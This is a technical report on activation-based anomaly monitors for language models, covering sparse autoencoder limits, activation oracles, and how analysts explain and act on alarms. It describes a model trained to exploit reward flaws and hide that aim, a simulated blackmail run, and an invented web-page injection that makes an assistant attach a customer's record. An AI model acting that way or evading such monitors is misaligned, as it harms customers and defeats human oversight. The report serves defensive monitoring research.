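Entry 1 changes with all three features, and a value of −1 fits both code and weapons. A weighted sum of the entries along each feature's direction works better. For French text, the sums are 2 for French and −1 each for code and weapons. Setting negative sums to zero, as an SAE does, leaves only French.

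When two features are active, the readings are wrong. For example, code with French comments gives 1 for French and 1 for code, when both should be 2. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

Two features typically interfere less in a large model because its representations have more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 1/64. But if 100 features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with the reading of another feature is typically about 0.16, so weak readings are unreliable.

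### A distance adds up thousands of deviations

Even if every direction had a name, a Mahalanobis distance might not single out any of them. Along the principal directions of the baseline, the squared distance is a sum:

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_i \cdot (x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here u_i is one of the d directions and λ_i is the variance of trusted activations along it. With 4,096 directions and Gaussian activations, an input with a squared distance of 4,396 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, but its average term is only 1.07, compared with the usual 1. If the excess is spread evenly, no particular direction stands out to show the reviewer.

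Sorting the terms by size can mislead, because a list of the five most unusual directions would look alarming for almost any input. An ordinary input is more than three standard deviations from the mean along about 11 directions, and its largest term is usually around 13.

The directions that set off an alarm may also be ones nobody has studied. If trusted activations have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, a shift of 0.05 adds 25 to the squared distance. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, a shift of 5 adds only 0.25. An SAE, however, is trained to minimise squared reconstruction error. Leaving out the shift of 5 adds 25 to that error, 10,000 times as much as leaving out the shift of 0.05, so the SAE may well have no feature for the direction that set off the alarm. Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of attacks in dimensions that vary little on clean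 inputs, so this is a practical concern.

A monitor can raise an alarm because two common features that almost never occur together are both active. A list of the active features would include both but wouldn't show that the combination was unusual.

### Threats without a feature of their own

An SAE may have no feature for a threat that was missing from its training text. The encoder then represents the threat with the features it has. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an unknown attack moves the activation along (0.5, 0.87) with strength 2. This gives (1, 1.73), the same activation as code with French comments, so the reviewer would get a clear but wrong explanation.

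Rare features are hard to learn even when they appear in the training data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example combined about 20 of them. Some features were active in 6% of examples and others in only about three in a million. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features for each input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

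When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but BatchTopK, another SAE type, recovered only 3 while still explaining about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The test is artificial, since features in real models are correlated and nobody knows how many there are. However, the bias towards frequent features is bad for a monitor meant to catch rare events.

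More training data doesn't always make an SAE's features easier to interpret. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together in the training data, an SAE has no reliable way to separate them. For example, if every urgent request in the data is also a customer complaint, the SAE may learn one feature for both. A reviewer could then mistake an urgent instruction hidden in a web page for a complaint.

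### Different features on each training run

If SAEs found the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model and data should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, matching encoder and decoder directions separately. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

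For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. The share of features without a match fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

At least one of the unmatched features was meaningful. It was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatic description predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.865. The closest feature in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. One SAE might therefore provide a clear explanation for an alarm on a legal document, while another provides a useless one.

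How much SAEs disagree depends on their design and training. Older SAEs, trained with the penalty on total feature size, agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger SAEs agreed less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

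*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains how two SAEs could share few features yet both describe a concept correctly. A model may represent a concept such as the date of an event along a curve rather than as a single direction. One SAE could cover that curve with features for the 1910s, 1920s and 1930s, and another could divide it at different years. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly distinguishes features, which vary between runs, from the subspaces they span, which are more reproducible.

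If this is right, SAEs can still describe a model, but a reviewer should read their features in groups. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, inspecting one direction alone may reveal no meaning or suggest a false one.

Matching can also use features' effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing matched features. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether a feature that passes also keeps its name in the other sparse autoencoder (SAE).

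### Splitting and absorption

The size of an SAE also affects which features it learns. A small SAE might have one feature for weapons, while a larger one has separate features for knives, rifles and explosives. This is called feature splitting. It means no single level of detail is correct, and an operator who moves to a larger SAE has to relabel the features.

Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a general feature for words that start with L alongside a specific one for the word "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion" because the specific feature already covers it. The label "starts with L" is then right almost every time the feature is active, but an inactive feature doesn't show that a word starts with another letter. In a monitor, a "request for dangerous information" feature could stay inactive on nerve gas because a chemistry feature has absorbed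 that case. Newer designs called Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, have reduced the problem.

### The part that the features leave out

Every activation also has a remainder that the SAE's features don't describe:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. One that used 160 features per token explained 85% of the variance, leaving 15% in the remainder e. No features explain a deviation that lies entirely in e, and its Mahalanobis distance could be large even if it contributes little to the total variance.

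The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can contain information about harm. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from training linear probes to detect harmful requests. They trained the probes on either the original activations of Gemma 2 9B or SAE reconstructions of them. The probes trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on new kinds of data, so the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

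Some detectors, such as Chen and colleagues' LearnedMask-LoRA, score the remainder itself, so listing the active features can't fully explain their alarms.

### Readable features in random networks

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its features shouldn't reveal any learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on versions of the same models with random weights.

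Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 sampled features from each SAE, based on examples that strongly activated each feature. It was then given new examples with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for random and trained models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models.

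Random networks can produce readable features because they don't destroy the structure of their input. If the word "small" always enters the network as the same vector, the activations it produces stay recognisable after random processing, and an SAE can learn a feature for the word. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues also compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network. The three features were still visible in the output.

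The features of trained and random models differed, but the average scores didn't reflect this. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, whereas in the random models they mostly remained tied to one or a few. An operator therefore can't cite a high average readability score as evidence that features reflect the model's reasoning, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

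Korznikov and colleagues made the SAE random instead of the model. In their closest comparison, they gave each feature a random direction and let training turn it by at most 37°:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from the features' labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy when classifying texts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
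| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A turn of 37° still leaves a lot of room for learning. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, two unrelated directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. Turning one by 37° towards the other can raise this to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions therefore helps, though the usual tests detect this poorly. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

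Learned features have clearly beaten random ones elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match biomedical terms, giving rare features more weight. SAE features beat a random dictionary of the same size and with the same weighting by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random features did worse than the original activations, so sparsity and rarity weighting alone don't explain the result. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because 11% of the random features were never active on the data used to set their threshold.

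### What automatic labels get wrong

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features or more, too many for people to label, so a language model usually labels them. The labels can be badly wrong. In one of Heap and colleagues' random models, a feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville (a city), Stark Raving Solutions (a company) and Tony Stark (the Marvel character). Its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reviewer who saw only that label might think an alarm involving this feature was related to authority.

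Vague labels can pass the usual tests. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, tested each label on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't. A language model had to predict from the label whether each text activated the feature. If a feature responded only to Supreme Court citations, the label "legal writing" would score well, because few random texts are about law. Testing the label on legal writing without such citations would show that it is too broad.

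Averaging interpretability scores over features can also hide a problem, as Smith and colleagues argue, because the most frequently active features tend to be hard to interpret. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 features with good labels, each active on 0.5% of tokens, and 100 features with no sensible label, each active on half of all tokens. Then 99% of the features have good labels, but about half of those active on a typical token don't. Smith and colleagues suggest weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

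*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to predict aspects of clinical trials, includes a test that starts from a feature's label. A language model writes passages about the concept in the label, and the test measures whether the feature is more active on these than on passages about other labels. SAE features did better on this test than single neurons or random directions. The test is useful for a monitor because it can reveal a feature that does not activate when the concept in its label is present.

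### Whether SAE features are useful in practice

A more direct test is whether SAEs help with a task people care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, using 113 classification tasks that ranged from detecting front-page headlines to identifying Italian topics. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B, along with classifiers that used only 16 or 128 SAE features.

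They then used validation data to pick the best method for each task, and compared test results with and without SAEs among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the SAE classifier did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. Including it gave no average benefit when examples were few or mostly from one class. The SAE classifier also did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

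How well SAEs did depended heavily on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs in a task where the classifier used each feature's highest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, SAEs won on 19.6% of tasks against ordinary probes that read only the last token, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they say that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

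The Google DeepMind experiments are closer to a security monitor. Smith and colleagues trained probes on harmful requests, some of which used jailbreaks, and on harmless requests. Some of the harmless requests only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They tested the probes on other datasets with different jailbreaks.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. A probe that used a single SAE feature was much worse. One that used about 20 features fitted the training data well but did noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues said they would give SAE research a lower priority, though they didn't consider SAEs useless.

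Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what these experiments show. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a probe with labelled examples doesn't need anyone to understand the features. He would rather test cases where a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. In one such experiment, he and his colleagues removed gender from a classifier that predicted people's professions, without any data that separated gender from profession. However, deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive.

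Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Other failed applications and known SAE faults such as absorption also led him to change his mind. A commenter suggested that the model may instead have its own concept that is very close, but not identical, to harmful intent. An SAE feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's definition, but it might better predict what the model will do.

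Both sides largely agree that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses. Kenny Peng and colleagues take this position in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset through a feature for ungrammatical sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, although logistic regression could also find many of the errors.

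Searching for unknown threats is a kind of discovery, so SAEs may be more useful for explaining alarms than one would expect from their results as harm detectors. But these discoveries came from comparing many texts, and a reviewer looking at a single alarm has only one, so any explanation drawn from an SAE is a hypothesis to check.

### Prediction, label and cause

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different claims about a feature as if they were the same:

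| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The feature predicts harm | Compare its values on harmful inputs and on harmless ones with similar topics and formats |
| The feature has a correct, readable label | Have someone predict from the label alone when the feature is active on new texts |
| The feature causes the behaviour | Change the feature while the model runs and see whether the behaviour changes |

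A feature can be a good predictor even when its label is wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one feature identified Italian topics with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A feature can also have a correct label and predict well for reasons unrelated to the task. One feature separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often. A monitor that relied on this feature would fail as soon as someone changed the formatting.

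Even a correct feature label may apply only to familiar inputs. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, and it wasn't active on the French phrase for "living room". A harm feature with the same limitation would miss attacks in other languages, and a reviewer might take its inactivity as a sign that the input is safe.

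Testing for a cause requires an intervention. To test whether they could change a fact, Korznikov and colleagues replaced some of the SAE features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" as the model processed the word. The edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still said that Parisians speak French. A successful edit is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't prove that the features are the model's own units, because the SAE whose feature directions were kept near random ones did equally well.

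A direction that predicts a model's behaviour may have no effect on that behaviour. Another commenter on the DeepMind post reported that linear probes had found directions that classified texts well, but changing activations along those directions did not steer the model. A feature that helps cause harmful behaviour can also be a poor predictor of harm. In the nerve-gas jailbreak disguised as a stage play, a feature for fictional dialogue might help cause the model to comply, and removing it might restore the refusal. But the same feature is active when playwrights make harmless requests, so blocking every request that activates it would mostly affect harmless users.

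A failed intervention is inconclusive too. If a concept lies along a curve, changing one feature may push the activation off the curve into a state the model never normally reaches. The behaviour might then stay the same or become incoherent, even though the concept matters. It is better to change a group of related features together and compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, a control that Wen and colleagues also used.

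The evidence needed about a feature depends on the decision it will inform. To block a request, an operator needs features that predict harm on realistic traffic, but doesn't strictly need to know what they mean. A reviewer who must explain the block also needs feature labels that stay accurate on new text. An engineer trying to remove a backdoor needs to know which features cause its behavior, because deleting a feature that merely accompanies the trigger would leave the backdoor in place.

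## Explaining an alarm to the person who must act on it

An analyst who receives an alarm can dismiss it, hold the model's answer while someone checks, or open a longer investigation. The anomaly score alone gives little basis for choosing, so the analyst needs to find out what was unusual and whether it affected the output. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Split the score into contributions from separate directions.
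2. Find the tokens and layers that contribute most.
3. Retrieve the nearest normal inputs and the most similar earlier alarms.
4. Read the labels of the most unusual SAE features, or a description that a language model generates from the activation.
5. Remove or restore the suspect direction and see whether the output changes.

Software can prepare the first three for every alarm. The fifth takes much more effort, and since most alarms are false, an analyst has time to do it for only a few. No published trial seems to have tested the whole procedure with human analysts, so the evidence comes from studies of single steps, and most of those studies had other aims.

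### Splitting the score by direction

Each principal direction contributes its squared deviation, divided by its variance on trusted inputs, to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Suppose activations have only four entries, and therefore four principal directions, and an input raises an alarm:

| Direction | Deviation from average | Variance on trusted inputs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 |
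| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Total | | | 18.25 |

Direction 4 accounts for 88% of the total, although the deviation along it is the smallest. The total averages 4 on trusted inputs. If activations are Gaussian, only about one trusted input in 900 reaches 18.25.

The split is exact, so it identifies the directions that raised the score, but it depends on how the operator fitted the baseline. A shrinkage weight of 1% would raise the variance along direction 4 from 0.01 to about 0.11. That direction's contribution would fall from 16 to 1.4, and the input would look normal. The software must therefore use the same variances for the split as for the score.

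With thousands of directions, even a harmless input has a few that contribute heavily to its anomaly score. One way to check whether an alarm's largest contribution is unusual is to compare it with the largest contribution from each held-out clean input. If it is higher than all of them, the analyst has a specific direction to examine. If it is ordinary but the total score is high, the deviation is spread across many directions, and no single one will explain it. Adding up the contributions of directions with nearly equal variances also helps, because refitting the baseline can rotate such directions into each other.

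### Finding the tokens and layers

If the monitor scores every token or every window of tokens, the software can list the highest-scoring passages. If it scores only the last prompt token, the software can delete one passage at a time and recalculate the score. Suppose a prompt scores 60, and deleting one paragraph lowers the score to 22, while deleting any other leaves it above 55. The analyst should read that paragraph first. This method can fail if an attacker repeats an instruction, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place, so the software should also try deleting larger blocks.

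Doda caught missed jailbreaks by probing the tokens of the original request, which gives some support for examining passages separately. But Doda already had the location of the request, which an analyst doesn't have.

The layer is a weaker clue. Min and colleagues found a link between depth and type of attack, but it had too many exceptions for an analyst to rely on.

### Comparing with normal inputs and earlier alarms

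The software should retrieve the trusted inputs nearest to the flagged input, by the monitor's own distance, and those furthest along the direction that contributed most to the alarm. The nearest inputs suggest what the flagged input resembles, and the furthest ones suggest what the direction responds to. If they are all tables of figures and the flagged input is an unusually long table, the likely explanation is a benign shift.

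Earlier alarms are useful because reviewers have already judged them. If reviewers found 38 of the 40 most similar alarms harmless, the best estimate is that 5% of such alarms are harmful, though the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Such comparisons can work if harmful text and unfamiliar but harmless text tend to fall into different clusters, as they did in Chen and colleagues' tests. An attacker could still try to imitate the kind of text whose alarms reviewers usually dismiss, so similarity shouldn't be the only reason for dismissing an alarm.

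### Reading feature labels

For each unusual SAE feature, the analyst should see its label, its usual range of values, some texts that activate it, and how often the label was right on new texts. Labels can be wrong even when an SAE scores well on average, so the operator has to test the individual features that appear in alarms. If a label fits 45 of 50 test texts, its true accuracy is probably between 78% and 97%. If each of five labels has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 41% chance that at least one is wrong.

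SAE features did not reliably help an investigation in the most relevant test, reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. The SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim behind them. A tool that describes activations in sentences did help, even when the agent had no access to the training data.

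### Asking for an explanation in words

Early tools of this kind, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, inserted an activation into a language model that had not been trained to describe activations. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which added that training. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they used a language model to write prompts that gave a target model a known property, such as a persona, and to write questions and answers about that property. They then fine-tuned a second model to answer the questions from the target's activations. The review lists weak generalisation as one of the method's limitations.

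Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on more varied data. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and it works like this:

1. The software records one or more activations from the target model.
2. It writes a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question.
3. After the oracle's second layer, it adds each recorded activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

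$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

4. The oracle generates an answer.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the target model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much data for it as they like.

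The formula in step 3 keeps the direction of v but discards its length, so if an unusually long activation caused an alarm, the oracle would receive nothing unusual.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that conceal information. In one test, the target model's output hinted at a secret word without including it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the target followed encoded instructions while concealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Oracles for open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about fictional people whose details appeared only in the target's fine-tuning data. These tests are hard, and the oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of the four main tasks, but they were wrong too often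 for an analyst to rely on them.

#### How these tools invent explanations

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when confidence is low, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything about the model's internal state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised the concern that such tools may only reconstruct the input text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the analyst could get the same answer by reading the prompt.

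A question can lead an oracle to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an oracle that explained a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks with a made-up reason about memorable brand names. Rewording a question also changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An analyst should therefore start with "What is this text about?" rather than "Is the user asking for a weapon?", because the second question suggests an answer.

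Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Most of their practical advice also applies to an analyst:

- Use more than one activation. On a question about why a model was about to change course, an oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last token alone and 2.10 with the last 50 tokens.
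- Don't take "no" at face value. Some oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On one task, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but ranking inputs by the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83.
- Ask repeatedly. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only words that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94.3% were right.

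In 1,000 cases, the last rule would give about 183 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and no answer in the other 806. It can't detect an error that the oracle makes every time.

#### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. One language model turns the activation into a short description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

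The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks covered only claims about the input text, and nobody can check claims about the model's internal reasoning in the same way.

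A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance can raise an alarm over a small deviation, such as the one along direction 4. The autoencoder, like an SAE, is unlikely to describe such a small deviation, and its description may therefore be accurate but unrelated to the alarm. An analyst could instead give an oracle the difference between the flagged activation and its nearest normal neighbour. Karvonen and colleagues got useful answers from differences between two versions of a model, but the approach seems untested on alarms.

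### What cannot be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

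$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Only about 25 of these word directions were clearly active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, but they had a large effect on what the model could report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, then replaced its internal representation of that item with the representation of another. Replacing only the part made of word directions, about 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5%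 when they replaced only the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this small part to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a limited store of information that many processes in the brain can use. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and an analyst can use the lens without accepting the comparison.

In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its reply. At a token inside those results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The same words could appear whether the model resisted an attack or went along with it, so an analyst who sees "fraud" still has to check the output.

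An input isn't necessarily safe just because the lens shows nothing suspicious. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked it for the length of a line. Some information therefore guides the model's behaviour without passing through the part of its internal representations that it can verbalise, and the researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass that part.

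More than 90% of an activation's variance lies outside that part. The share of alarms that can't be explained in words can differ from this figure, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by variance and can give great weight to a small component. Still, a monitor that scores every direction will raise some alarms that no description of this kind can explain. The lens's output is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, where Min and colleagues saw jailbreaks cause the largest deviations.

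### Changing the suspect direction

To find out whether a deviation affects the output, the analyst can set it to zero and run the prompt again. If u is the suspect direction, with length 1, and μ is the baseline average, the new activation is

$$h' = h - \big(u \cdot (h-\mu)\big)\,u$$

This restores the normal value along u and leaves the other principal directions alone. The analyst should compare the result with an unchanged run and with a change of the same size in a random direction. If the suspicious behaviour stops only in the run that restores u, the direction probably helps to cause it. Adding the deviation to a similar harmless input tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour.

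A concept's presence in the lens is not enough to show that the model's output depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens both when the model was asked to name the language and when it was asked to continue the passage. After they exchanged the internal directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model named the language as "French" but still continued the passage in Spanish.

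A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme and used the edited description to change the activation. This worked about half the time. Both teams knew what they were looking for, but an analyst usually won't know that.

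Causal tests can also make a model more dangerous. In a simulated company where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, it never tried in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13 of 180. Analysts should therefore run these tests only in a copy of the system that can't send emails, spend money or change files.

### A made-up alarm

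In an invented case, a company's assistant answers customers' emails and can attach files to its replies. A customer asks about delivery times, and the assistant opens a supplier's web page to find them. The monitor compares the page with a baseline of trusted web pages along 20 principal directions. The squared distance is 61, above the threshold of 38, which the operator set for a 1% false positive rate. The software holds the reply immediately, because nobody can take back a sent email.

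1. **Direction.** One direction contributes 34 of the 61. The largest single contribution on 1,000 clean pages was 17.
2. **Location.** Deleting a two-line notice at the foot of the page lowers the score to 25. The notice tells "automated systems" to include the customer's account record with any enquiry.
3. **Comparison.** The nearest trusted pages are instructions for programmers. The most similar earlier alarm involved a notice asking search engines to visit less often, and a reviewer dismissed it.
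4. **Description.** The most unusual feature has the label "requests to attach documents", which fitted 45 of 50 test texts. Eight of ten generated descriptions mention an instruction to send information. Three also mention a password, but there is none on the page, so the analyst ignores that detail.
5. **Cause.** In a copy of the system that can't send email, the assistant attaches the account record in 9 of 10 runs. Restoring the suspect direction reduces this to 1 of 10, while a random change of the same size leaves it at 9. Without the notice, the assistant never attaches the record.

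After the fourth step, the notice could still have been an innocent message to the supplier's own software. The fifth step makes the decision easy, because the assistant would disclose the customer's record whatever the supplier intended. The analyst blocks the reply and checks whether the assistant has read the same page before.

If the assistant had attached nothing in any of the ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, so the analyst should read the held reply before releasing it. If the unusual passage had been a long delivery table with no instructions, the analyst could have dismissed the alarm after the third step.

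### Acting without an explanation

Sometimes all five steps fail. The score is spread over hundreds of directions, no passage stands out, and the generated descriptions disagree. Holding the answer can still be worthwhile if a delay costs little and the possible harm is large. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that a hold would prevent, and C is the cost of the hold, it is worth holding the answer when

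$$pL > C$$

Suppose a successful attack would cost $10,000 and a hold costs $5. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.013% of alarms were real at a false positive rate of 5%. The expected loss is then $1.30 per alarm, so a hold isn't worth it. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, up to 1.3% of alarms were real, and the expected loss is up to $130.

Failing to explain an alarm can also be evidence of an attack. Suppose analysts can't find a harmless explanation for 10% of false alarms and 40% of real attacks. Real attacks are then four times as likely as false alarms to go unexplained, so if an alarm had a 1.3% chance of being an attack, failing to explain it raises that chance to about 5%. An operator can estimate these rates by mixing known attacks into the analysts' queue.

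An unexplained alarm justifies measures that are easy to reverse, such as holding an answer, asking the user to confirm an action or switching off a tool for the rest of the session, but it is too weak a reason to close someone's account. If many unrelated users start triggering unexplained alarms along the same direction just after an update, the analyst should suspect the model or its software before the users. Either way, the analyst should record the alarm as unexplained rather than harmless, so that nobody later adds the input to the trusted data by mistake.

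## Running the monitor in real time at an acceptable cost

The monitor has to score every request while a user waits. Most anomaly scores take little computation compared with running the model. Moving activations between machines can take longer than computing the score, and so can the stronger check that usually follows a suspicious score.

### What the arithmetic costs

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 entries per activation, about the size of Llama 3 8B. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model needs about 16 billion operations to process a token. (Attention over a long text adds more, which this sum leaves out.)

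A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the activation's 4,096 entries, or about 8,000 operations. A Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance multiplies the activation's deviation from the mean by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes about 34 million operations.

| Check on one token | Operations | Share of the model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,000 | 0.00005% |
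| Linear probe, 32 layers | 262,000 | 0.002% |
| Distance along 20 principal directions, one layer | 164,000 | 0.001% |
| Full-covariance distance, one layer | 34 million | 0.2% |
| Full-covariance distance, 32 layers | 1.1 billion | 6.7% |
| SAE encoder with 16,384 features | 134 million | 0.8% |

Only the full-covariance distance at every layer adds noticeable computation, and an operator can roughly halve it by splitting the inverse covariance matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose. The distance needs only one of the two, and almost half of that matrix's entries are zero and can be skipped.

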